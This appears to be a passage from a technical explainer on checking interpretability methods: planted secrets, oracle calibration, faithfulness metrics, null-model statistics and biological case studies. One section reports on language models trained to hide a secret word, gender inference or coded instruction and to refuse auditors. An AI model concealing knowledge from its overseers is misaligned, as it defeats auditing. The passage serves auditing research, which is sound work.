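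The table gives the results for ordinary questions. Ratings for the instruction are out of 100. The figures in brackets come from a control in which Cywiński and colleagues applied the same methods to the original model, before it had learned the secret.

| What the auditor received besides the text | Secret word | User's gender | Coded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 42% | 52% | 24 |
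| Likely next words, computed from a middle layer | 84% (19%) | 68% (52%) | 19 (13) |
| Words whose vectors lie closest to the activations | 85% (30%) | 56% (49%) | 49 (27) |
| Labels of active SAE features | 62% (19%) | 85% (50%) | 20 (6) |
| Words closest to the active SAE features | 85% (9%) | 58% (42%) | 35 (14) |

The methods that read activations usually helped the auditor, and the control suggests that the help came from the planted knowledge. Information from the original model did not help the auditor on the gender task and badly misled it on the word task. That information helped slightly with the instruction in one case, because the original model could already decode some of the coded text.

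The ranking of the methods depended on the secret. SAE labels were the best source for the user's gender but the worst of the four for the secret word. Two methods lowered the auditor's score on the coded instruction. A researcher who tested only one kind of secret could easily choose a method that does poorly on the others.

Cywiński and colleagues also asked the models about their secrets directly, and the models mostly refused to answer. The methods that read activations still raised the auditor's success from 50% to between 58% and 87% for gender, but only from 1% to at most 4% for the secret word. Their explanation is that a model can refuse without using the secret word, so its activations may not contain the word at that moment. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the knowledge, which may be in the weights but absent from the activations under study.

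Some methods that used only the model's text did better than any that read its internals. The best brought the auditor's success above 95% for gender and for the instruction, but only to 7% for the word. Tests on these secrets can therefore show whether a method finds something, but not whether finding it requires access to a network's internals. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person could perhaps uncover the secrets just by talking to the models for longer.

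### Calibration

An extraction method that is right half the time is much more useful if its confidence indicates which answers are right. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured calibration on the secret-word task. They used 20 versions of each target model, each with a different secret word. They collected activations while each version processed 100 prompts, and asked the oracle three questions about each set of activations. This gave 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

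The oracle received the activations but not the prompts, and the prompts didn't contain the secret word. An oracle that only reconstructed the prompt would therefore get the answer wrong, which removes the text-inversion problem described in the previous section. Without the activations, the oracle could be right at most one time in 20.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups. Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 30% confidence, of which 12 (30%) are right. Then:

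ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.30| = 0.09

An oracle can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for choosing between answers. In this example 57 of the 100 answers are right, so an oracle that always gave a confidence of 57% would have an ECE of 0. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC, which measures how well the confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The constant 57% would score 0.5. The table gives the range of results over four oracles.

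| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability the oracle assigns to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability of the answer's own words | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
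| Scores for a fixed list of 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another averaged higher numbers when it was wrong. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle wrote 100% for both a correct answer and an incorrect one. Agreement among sampled answers was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

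A fixed list of candidates worked best. When the oracles answered freely, most of their mistakes were generic words such as "secret" or "password", or empty answers. When Torrielli and colleagues scored only the 20 candidate words on the same samples, the right word came first in a third to a half of them. The oracles had evidently got more information from the activations than their free answers showed. Someone looking for unknown knowledge has no list of candidates, so for that case Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement among sampled answers, which took 20 times as much work as a single answer.

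The 6,000 samples provide less evidence than 6,000 independent samples would, because they involve only 20 secret words and accuracy varied about tenfold from word to word. The ranking of the methods seems reliable for this task, since it hardly changed when Torrielli and colleagues resampled the words. But an oracle that is well calibrated on secret words may not be well calibrated on other subjects, such as a model's goals. Checking that would require a separate set of known answers, which nobody has for most subjects.

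### Testing faithfulness metrics

Researchers can also use planted knowledge to test a metric. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested seven metrics meant to measure whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. They edited facts in the models to get pairs of explanations where they knew which one was faithful.

One of their questions was "Is Rihanna a singer?" They edited one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another copy to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, so their answers don't distinguish them. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good metric applied to the first copy should therefore give this explanation a higher score than "she is a lawyer". Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs that a metric gets right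 its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

A metric that puts 60 of 100 pairs in the right order has a diagnosticity of 0.6, and one that assigned random scores would get about 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava measured diagnosticity on four tasks (checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps) with two models, which gave eight results for each metric. They used two versions of CC-SHAP, one for explanations written before the answer and one for explanations written after it.

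| Metric | What it checks | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer stays the same when the explanation is reworded | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether a mistake in the explanation changes the answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Early answering | Whether cutting the explanation short changes the answer | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the explanation with dots changes the answer | 0.27 | 0.82 |
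| CC-SHAP, explanation first | Whether the same input words matter for the explanation and the answer | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | The same | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps to predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No metric was significantly better than 0.50 on all four tasks with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Even at its best, it put about four pairs in ten in the wrong order.

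The scores near zero arise partly because diagnosticity counts ties as failures. Simulatability and counterfactual edits produce coarse scores, so both explanations in a pair often get the same one. For example, on the fact-checking task with one model, the filler-token metric had a diagnosticity of 0.82 when it measured how far the answer's probability moved, but 0.01 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. A metric that produces mostly ties is not much use for comparing explanations, but it doesn't systematically score the unfaithful ones higher.

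The test also depends on whether the edits worked. If a copy of the model still treats Rihanna as a singer, neither explanation is faithful to it. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities the edited model assigned to the two explanations, assuming the faithful one should be more probable. It nearly always was for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, which required the model to accept a false capital for a well-known country. The most extreme CC-SHAP scores, both high and low, came from the analogy task, so we can learn little about CC-SHAP from them.

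Failed edits can't explain all the poor results, though. On the fact-checking task, where the edits worked well, the filler-token metric scored 0.82 with one model and 0.28 with the other. A researcher who had tested it only on the first model would have thought it quite good. Using larger models, with up to 72 billion weights, didn't consistently improve the results.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made their edits by stating the new facts in the prompt. They repeated three of the tasks on one model, changing its weights instead. The metrics scored lower on average, but those that did well with one kind of edit mostly did well with the other. All of these metrics judge explanations that a model writes about itself, so the results are not direct evidence about interchange interventions or circuit faithfulness. They do show that a sensibly defined metric can still fail to pick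 out the faithful explanation.

### Does planted knowledge resemble learned knowledge?

Planted knowledge can be easier to find than knowledge a network picks up in ordinary training. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on data about the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret in general, so methods that read activations became unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then retrained these models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in. Anyone who trains a test model on narrow data risks the same problem, which is hard to notice because it makes the method look better.

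Each secret also came from one short round of training, whereas a large model learns most of what it knows over a much longer process with several stages. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned through the longer process may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. In Torrielli and colleagues' study, the oracle and its target were also the same chat model with different small sets of added weights. An oracle may do worse on a target that represents things differently.

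Planted secrets also differ from other knowledge in a network because the people who plant them can always put them into words. The auditor in the word task started with the information that the secret was a single English word, and a list of words near the activations is well suited to finding one. The knowledge a researcher hopes to find in a chess program or a medical network may be a pattern that has no name, so good results on "gold" and "moon" provide little evidence that a method would find it.

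In one respect, planted secrets may be harder to find than ordinary knowledge. The models with secrets were trained to refuse to reveal them, whereas nobody trained the pneumonia networks to conceal what they had learned about asthma. A method that does poorly on planted secrets might therefore do better on ordinary knowledge. This applies most clearly to methods that question the model, because they rely on its replies, which may be refusals.

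Researchers can get around some of these differences by planting several kinds of knowledge and varying how they plant it. A method that finds a word, an inference about the user and an instruction, in models trained differently, has passed a harder test than one that finds 20 words all planted the same way. But planted examples can't show how often a method misses natural knowledge, because measuring that would require a complete list of what the network has learned.

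### Networks with nothing to find

Null models contain no planted knowledge, so the question of whether it is realistic doesn't arise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a well-known 2009 demonstration in brain research. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in its brain where the signal appeared related to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

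The paper repeats this with BERT, an early language model from Google, after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations at each layer. They then found the directions in which these averages varied most and tested whether a sentence's position along each one correlated with whether the review was positive. Several directions passed the usual test of statistical significance (p < 0.05), although the network had learned nothing about films or language.

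They also trained a probe on the same activations, and it identified positive reviews better than chance. The probe could do this because a random network still gives each word its own list of numbers and its layers preserve some information about the words, so the average for a sentence depends on which words it contains. A probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" tend to go with bad reviews.

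A probe's accuracy on a trained network is often better compared with its accuracy on a random network than with chance. Suppose a probe identifies positive reviews with 75% accuracy in a trained network and 72% in one with random weights. The first result is 25 points better than guessing (50%), but training can account for only 3 of those points.

### Comparing a result with random networks

*Dead Salmons* turns this comparison into a statistical test:

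1. Run the extraction method on the trained network and record its score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Create B null networks, for example by drawing new random weights B times.
3. Run the whole method again on each null network, which includes training a new probe for it, and record the scores.
4. Count how many null scores are at least as high as the score for the trained network.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

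Suppose B is 99 and four of the null scores are at least as high as the observed one. Then p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. The trained network is in the top five of 100 networks, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time if it were no different from the random ones.

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself and keeps p above zero, since no finite number of comparisons could justify a p of zero. The lowest possible p is 1 / (B + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 null networks and about 0.048 with 20. Twenty null networks are therefore just enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, and only if the trained network scores better than all of them.

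Random weights throughout the network are only one option. Each kind of null model removes something different, so each one answers a different question.

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| New random weights everywhere | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, but the trained numbers for each word kept | Do the layers add anything to what the word representations already contain? |
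| One part of the network reset to random weights | Does the result depend on that part? |
| The activations at one layer rotated at random | Does the result depend on these particular units? |
| A version from earlier in training | Did the network learn this late or early? |
| Labels shuffled among the inputs | Could the probe reach this score by fitting noise? |

The choice of null model matters because a result can pass one test and fail another. For example, a random rotation hardly affects a linear probe, since the probe can use the rotated directions equally well. But it scrambles the individual units, so it is a useful comparison for the claim that a certain unit detects dogs. Several of these null models also take little compute because they don't require retraining the target network.

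*Dead Salmons* reports three probe experiments, each with 100 null networks. In the first, probes on every layer of the trained BERT identified positive film reviews much better than guessing, but they weren't significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT on any layer. The advantage over the random versions grew towards the later layers, so training probably added something that the test wasn't sensitive enough to confirm. The result applies to averaged activations from 1,000 sentences and doesn't show that BERT can't represent sentiment.

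In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They did significantly better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The other layers also contained this information, but much of it was available from the words alone.

The third experiment used a small language model from the Pythia family and tried to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The null networks had random layers but kept the trained numbers for each word. These numbers alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. That figure fell to about 38% by the last layer of the random networks but rose slightly in the trained network, where it ended about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but most of what a probe could read was there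 before the first layer. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have wrongly attributed all of it to the layers.

### Many tests at once

The dead salmon shows what happens when researchers run many tests and report the ones that pass. With a threshold of 0.05, a single test on pure noise has a 5% chance of passing. Twenty independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 200 tests will produce about ten on average. If a researcher tests all 131,072 features of an SAE for a link with asthma, about 6,500 will seem to have one by chance.

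The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, m. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false results among those accepted. The researcher ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 1/m of the threshold, the second with 2/m and so on. The researcher then accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

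Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four pass the 0.05 threshold. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.01, and only one passes. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the five values, in order, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and three pass. According to *Dead Salmons*, the correlations in the random BERT network were individually weak and would probably not have passed either correction.

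Correcting for multiple tests can require many null networks. For 200 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.00025, and a p-value that low needs at least 3,999 null networks. Researchers can use fewer null networks if they treat the search for the best score as part of the method. They run all 200 tests on the trained network and keep the best score, do the same on each null network, and then compare the trained network's best score with those of the null networks. This is one comparison, so 99 null networks are enough. However, it can only show that the best score is better than chance, and doesn't show how many of the other scores are.

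Researchers may not report every test they ran. A researcher who tries probes on 12 layers, or rewords a question to a verbalizer several times, and then presents the best result has made several comparisons. Such choices can have a large effect. One of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. Choosing the better layer is reasonable, but the researcher should also choose the best layer for the null networks, or choose on one set of examples and test on another.

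### Features of random networks and random dictionaries

According to *Dead Salmons*, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs can produce features that look interpretable even when trained on transformers with random weights. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.) A likely reason is that the texts themselves have structure. For instance, Arabic text uses different characters from English, so it produces different activations even in a random network, and an SAE could learn an "Arabic text" feature from that difference. A readable label is therefore not evidence that the network learned the concept.

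*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the reverse comparison, in which the target network is real but part of the SAE is random. One version fixes the dictionary's directions at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. Another fixes the part that determines which features are active. These SAEs can adapt only partly to the network, so they serve as a null model for the extraction method.

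Researchers can test four common measures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by comparing a fully trained SAE with one that has random parts. The measures are how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, how interpretable its features are, how well a probe works with only a few of the features, and whether changing features has the intended effect on the model. If high scores on these measures show that an SAE has found the network's own features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher. If the two SAEs score about the same, even high scores are not evidence that an SAE has found those features.

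### Stability across training seeds

Training an SAE begins with random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Two SAEs with the same design, training data and target network can therefore learn different dictionaries if their seeds differ. Peng and colleagues' work on the theory of SAE features cites earlier studies that found this. A feature that appears with one seed and not with another may reflect the seed more than the network.

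To measure stability, researchers match the features of two SAEs by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Peng and colleagues counted two features as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7, and allowed each feature only one partner. If 600 of 1,000 features in one SAE have a partner in the other, 60% are stable by this standard.

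This share depends on the threshold and needs a baseline. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so chance would produce practically no matches at a threshold of 0.7. A simpler method trained on the same data is a better baseline. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that they shared 26–59% of their features. When they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the same data, at most 15% of the directions matched, and usually about 1%. The similarity of the text collections therefore can't explain all of the agreement between the SAEs.

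Their theory also predicts which features should be unstable. If an SAE has too few entries for all the concepts in the texts, it should find the common ones reliably but represent the rare ones inconsistently. In the experiments, common features were more likely to reappear in larger SAEs, as predicted. A small SAE may also merge several concepts into one feature. One SAE with about 4,000 entries had a single "transform" feature that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film series. An SAE with 131,072 entries had separate features for these. So a feature that disappears in a larger SAE may have split into more precise ones.

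These experiments varied the size of the SAEs and their training texts, so they don't directly show how much the seed matters. If a researcher retrains only the SAE with a new seed, the features that return are probably not accidents of a single training run. If the researcher instead retrains the target network and the same rule appears again, as in the consistency criterion of the 1990s, the rule probably reflects the training data. Even a rule that appears in every network can mislead people, as the asthma rule could have done, because all the networks learned from the same records.

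### What a null test leaves unproved

*Dead Salmons* calls protection against findings in random networks "a low bar". Passing the test shows that a network differs from the null networks on the chosen score, but not by how much. With enough data, a difference too small to matter can have a very low p-value. The size of the difference should therefore appear next to the p-value, as the geography experiment illustrates.

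Even if a probe beats every null network, the result is still only a correlation, so a researcher has to intervene on the activations to find out whether the trained network uses the information. Intervening on the null networks as well shows how large an effect the intervention has when there is no learned mechanism.

A low p-value also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits, because several incompatible explanations can each score far above the random networks. *Dead Salmons* treats this as a deeper problem than false positives, since a larger sample or a stricter correction won't solve it.

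A failed test is also inconclusive, as in the BERT experiments, because the inputs may already contain the information or the test may have too little data. It then helps to choose a property that a probe can't read directly from the words. For example, a probe for sarcasm in reviews should score lower on a random network than a probe for words such as "awful", so a high sarcasm score on the trained network would be better evidence that training produced it.

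## Is the extracted knowledge true of the world?

Null models and repeated training runs can show that a network learned something from its data, but not that what it learned is true. The network may have learned something false, in which case even a perfectly faithful extraction will reproduce the error.

Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict its data, whatever the cause of the pattern. Some patterns come from a confounder, which is a third factor that influences both a finding and an outcome. Two genes that don't affect each other may be active in the same cells because a third gene controls both. Similarly, grey hair predicts death because age causes both. The asthma rule arose in a related way, because asthma changed the treatment that patients received. Other patterns are artefacts of how people collected or processed the data.

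Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect a disease from blood samples. Staff froze the healthy volunteers' samples immediately but left the patients' samples unfrozen overnight, so the patients' DNA broke into shorter pieces. The network learns that short DNA fragments indicate the disease. A researcher who extracts this rule has described the network correctly, but the fragments are short because of how the samples were stored, not because of the disease.

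### Four checks

Researchers can check such a rule in four main ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Compare it with existing knowledge. If a database or an earlier paper already links short fragments to the disease, the rule becomes more plausible. But databases have errors and gaps, and a real discovery would have no match.
2. Test it on held-out data, meaning people from the same hospital whose samples played no part in the training. This can reveal a rule that only fits chance features of the training group. The storage rule would pass, because the held-out patients' samples also stood overnight.
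3. Test it on an independent sample that other people collected elsewhere. At a hospital that freezes every sample at once, the storage rule would fail. It would still pass at a hospital with the same habit as the first one.
4. Intervene in the world. A researcher could split each blood sample in two, freeze one half at once and leave the other overnight. If the delay alone shortens the fragments, storage could explain the rule.

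The order is approximate, since a large and varied independent sample can be more convincing than a badly designed experiment. The evidence needed also depends on the claim. The claim that short fragments identify patients needs testing only on people like those who will take the test. The claim that the disease shortens fragments is causal, so even a perfect score on an independent sample would leave other possible causes, such as a drug that most patients take.

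### The single-cell atlas

Cell biologists have built large databases of what genes do and run experiments that reduce the activity of thousands of genes, one at a time. Researchers can therefore test a claim about genes with both the weakest and the strongest of these checks, and the results sometimes differ greatly.

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively. They learn to predict some of a cell's gene activity from the rest. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained an SAE on every layer of both networks, which gave 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

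To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and looked for overlaps with groups of genes in five databases. Suppose a database lists 100 cell-division genes among 10,000 genes. Twenty genes picked at random would include 0.2 cell-division genes on average, and the chance of including five or more is about one in a million. So if five of a feature's top 20 genes are cell-division genes, the overlap is very unlikely to be luck.

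After correction for multiple comparisons, 45–59% of the features in each layer of Geneformer and 29–34% in each layer of scGPT matched at least one group. For example, one Geneformer feature responded most strongly to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

These matches suggest that the networks have learned which genes work together, but a network that had learned only correlations would produce many of the same matches, because such genes are often active in the same cells. The paper also gives no match rate for a network with random weights.

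Kendiukhov then tested whether Geneformer uses its features, by ablating 50 well-labelled ones in a single layer. Each feature received a specificity ratio:

specificity = |average change in output for genes that fit the label| / |average change for all other genes|

The median ratio was 2.36, and six of the 50 features had ratios above 10. The highest ratio, 114.5, came from average changes of about −0.208 and +0.002. Increases and decreases cancel out in these averages, so a feature that strongly raised the output for some unrelated genes and lowered it for others could still get a high ratio. The ratios may therefore overstate how specific the effects were.

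In scGPT the median was 0.98, so ablation affected matching genes no more than others. Kendiukhov suspects that the inputs caused this, because the original activity values were no longer available and every gene received the value 1.0 instead. The evidence for specific effects therefore comes from one layer of one network, and it is evidence only about that network. Geneformer may use a cell-division feature to predict the activity of cell-division genes without representing which of those genes controls which.

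### Turning genes down

A transcription factor is a protein that switches other genes, called its targets, on or off. To find out whether Geneformer's features reflect this kind of control, Kendiukhov used data from an earlier experiment with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a technique that turns down a chosen gene in living cells. The test had three steps:

1. Run Geneformer on 20 cells in which the experimenters had turned down a particular gene, and record the SAE features.
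2. Compare these with the features for untreated cells to find the ones that changed.
3. If the gene makes a transcription factor, check whether the top genes of the changed features include more of its known targets than chance would produce. The known targets came from TRRUST, one of the five databases.

Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, so Geneformer's activations reflected the interventions. But the changed features pointed to the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6%, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the standard for success.

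A second set of SAEs, trained on cells from more tissues, raised the count to 5 of 48. None of the three earlier successes was among the five, which suggests luck played a large part. The paper doesn't report how many factors would pass by chance, but if each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect two or three of the 48 to pass.

Kendiukhov concludes that the networks have learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others, and that the fault lies in Geneformer rather than in the SAEs. The result fits this conclusion, but other explanations are possible:

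- TRRUST contains only a fraction of the real targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Some features may have responded correctly and counted as failures.
- Each intervention changed only about 2.5 features on average, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets.
- All the treated cells came from one cell line, where some transcription factors may not control their usual targets.
- The SAE for this layer failed to capture about 18% of the variation in the activations. The second set of SAEs had different training cells but the same size and design, so both sets could have missed the same information.

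A useful control would apply the third step to the measured gene activity, without any network. If a factor's known targets did not stand out there either, we could not reasonably expect them to stand out in Geneformer's features.

In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov derived predictions about individual genes by ablating a feature in one layer and recording which features changed in later layers. If ablating feature A lowers feature B, then turning down one of A's top genes should lower the activity of B's top genes. The CRISPRi data covered 282,250 of these gene pairs, and the predicted direction was right for 56.4% of them.

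Kendiukhov compares this figure, 56.4%, with a chance level of 50%, but the real chance level may be higher. Depending on the network and cells, between 65% and 89% of ablation effects were decreases. Suppose that 80% of the predictions are decreases and that 60% of the measured changes are too (the second figure is invented). Predictions assigned to gene pairs at random would then be right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. Without the share of decreases in the CRISPRi data, nobody can tell whether 56.4% is better than chance.

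The other results were also weak. The correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the effects was 0.038. Its p-value was below 10⁻⁹² because there were so many gene pairs, but the predictions accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in the ranking. Kendiukhov also tested, for each of 599 genes, whether the predicted targets included more of the genes that actually responded than would be expected by chance. At the 0.05 threshold, 36 genes passed, but about 30 would pass by chance alone.

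The same circuits looked much better under weaker checks. When both features in a connection had database labels, they shared at least one label 53% of the time. Geneformer and scGPT also shared 1,142 connections between biological processes, about ten times as many as chance would produce. But both networks learned from the same kind of measurements, so they could easily have picked up the same correlations.

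Both papers are preprints by a single author, who also trained the SAEs and designed the tests. They rely on the same CRISPRi experiment, so the second does not independently confirm the first. They do show that a high rate of database matches reveals little about cause and effect. Geneformer's match rate was high, but neither comparison with the experiment gave clear evidence that it had learned which genes control which.

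### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, testing a claim on an independent group of patients is often the strongest check available, since researchers can't give people a disease to test a claim about it. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) reports such a check. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, studied Pleiades, a network with 7 billion weights that processes DNA fragments circulating in blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades.

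A classifier built on the activations of Pleiades, a neural network, could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation (small chemical marks on DNA), so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on it. Using probes, Goodfire found information about both methylation and fragment length in the network's last layer. To find the features that mattered, it then trained an SAE on that layer and used gradients to estimate how much a slight change in each feature would change the output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all of them correlated strongly with fragment length.

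That finding is about the network, so to test whether fragment length itself indicates Alzheimer's, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades. The training data came from 81 people, about half of them with a diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It then drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, chose the most useful candidates in each, and kept the 11 chosen at least 90 times.

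Even if none of the 2,478 candidates had any real connection with the disease, about 124 would pass a 0.05 threshold by chance. Resampling the same 81 people gives limited protection, because a strong difference that arose by chance will reappear in most resamples. Good performance on this group is therefore weak evidence of a real connection with the disease.

The more important test used 25 people from a separate cohort, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to other kinds of measures.

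| Measures in the classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from different cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

A confidence interval shows roughly which true values are compatible with the data. The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the AUROC. Suppose 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's (the actual number may differ). The AUROC would then depend on only 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person. If one patient's score fell from the highest to the lowest, 13 pairs would reverse order, and the AUROC would drop by about 0.08.

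The interval for fragment length lies just above 0.5, so the data suggest that the classifier is better than guessing, but they don't show whether it is barely useful or excellent. The interval for methylation includes both 0.5 and 0.78, so that classifier may be no better than guessing, or it may be as good as the one for fragment length.

The two classifiers' true scores may differ even though their confidence intervals overlap. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference, which here is 0.78 − 0.55 = 0.23. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard errors of the two scores are roughly 0.10 and 0.13. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16, and its interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.55, which includes zero.

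Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so their errors are probably not independent. A paired comparison would account for this by resampling the people many times and calculating the difference between the classifiers each time. This might give a narrower interval that excludes zero, but Goodfire's article doesn't report a paired comparison. Fragment length did better in this group, but the claim that it generalises better than methylation needs more data. Four times as many people would roughly halve the width of each interval.

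A larger study would still not show why fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire states that fragment length may track real pathology or may correlate with confounders, and that only laboratory experiments could establish a biological mechanism. Goodfire replaced each person's measurements with their ranks across genome regions to reduce differences between batches of samples. The second cohort also makes it less likely that the result comes from an artefact specific to the first. It doesn't rule out an artefact common to both, which could arise if both studies handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy people.

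Goodfire also applied its final classifier to data on Parkinson's disease, another illness in which nerve cells die. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. This suggests that the classifier doesn't simply detect any disease of this type. The result is weaker evidence against an artefact, because whatever affected the Alzheimer's samples could have been absent from the Parkinson's samples.

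Both companies have a commercial interest in a positive result, since the study promotes Goodfire's interpretability platform and Prima Mente's network. Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept and says validation in larger cohorts is under way. That validation would be more convincing if an outside group ran it with the 11 measures fixed in advance.

### Formulas and the laws of motion

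Physics is a good place to test whether extracted formulas are true, because many of its laws are known exactly. The usual tool is symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division into candidate formulas. It keeps the short ones that fit well, changes them a little, and repeats.

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) applied symbolic regression to the parts of a network instead of to raw data. Their network predicted the motion of simulated particles. One part produced a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network added up the messages each particle received, and a second part turned the total into an acceleration. The forces on a particle also add up to determine its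 acceleration, so the researchers hoped the messages would turn out to be forces.

Fitting each part separately also takes much less computation. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, separate searches cover two billion in total, while a joint search would have to cover a billion times a billion combinations.

The network's training determined whether its messages resembled the true forces. In one simulation, particles in two dimensions attracted each other by an inverse-square law. When each message had 100 unrestricted numbers, the true forces explained less than 1% of the variation in the main numbers. When Cranmer and colleagues added a penalty that pushed most of the numbers towards zero, the forces explained 99%. The same law had produced the data in both cases, so failing to extract it from the unrestricted network would not have been evidence against it.

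Cranmer and colleagues recovered the known force laws from their networks. The extracted formulas also predicted unfamiliar data better than the networks did. Zhou would count this difference as a defect if the formulas were meant to describe the networks, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to learn about the particles.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used this approach on the real solar system. They trained a network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, without telling it their masses. Symbolic regression on the part that computed forces produced Newton's law of gravitation:

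F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. When the researchers used this formula to re-estimate the masses, the results were very close to the true values.

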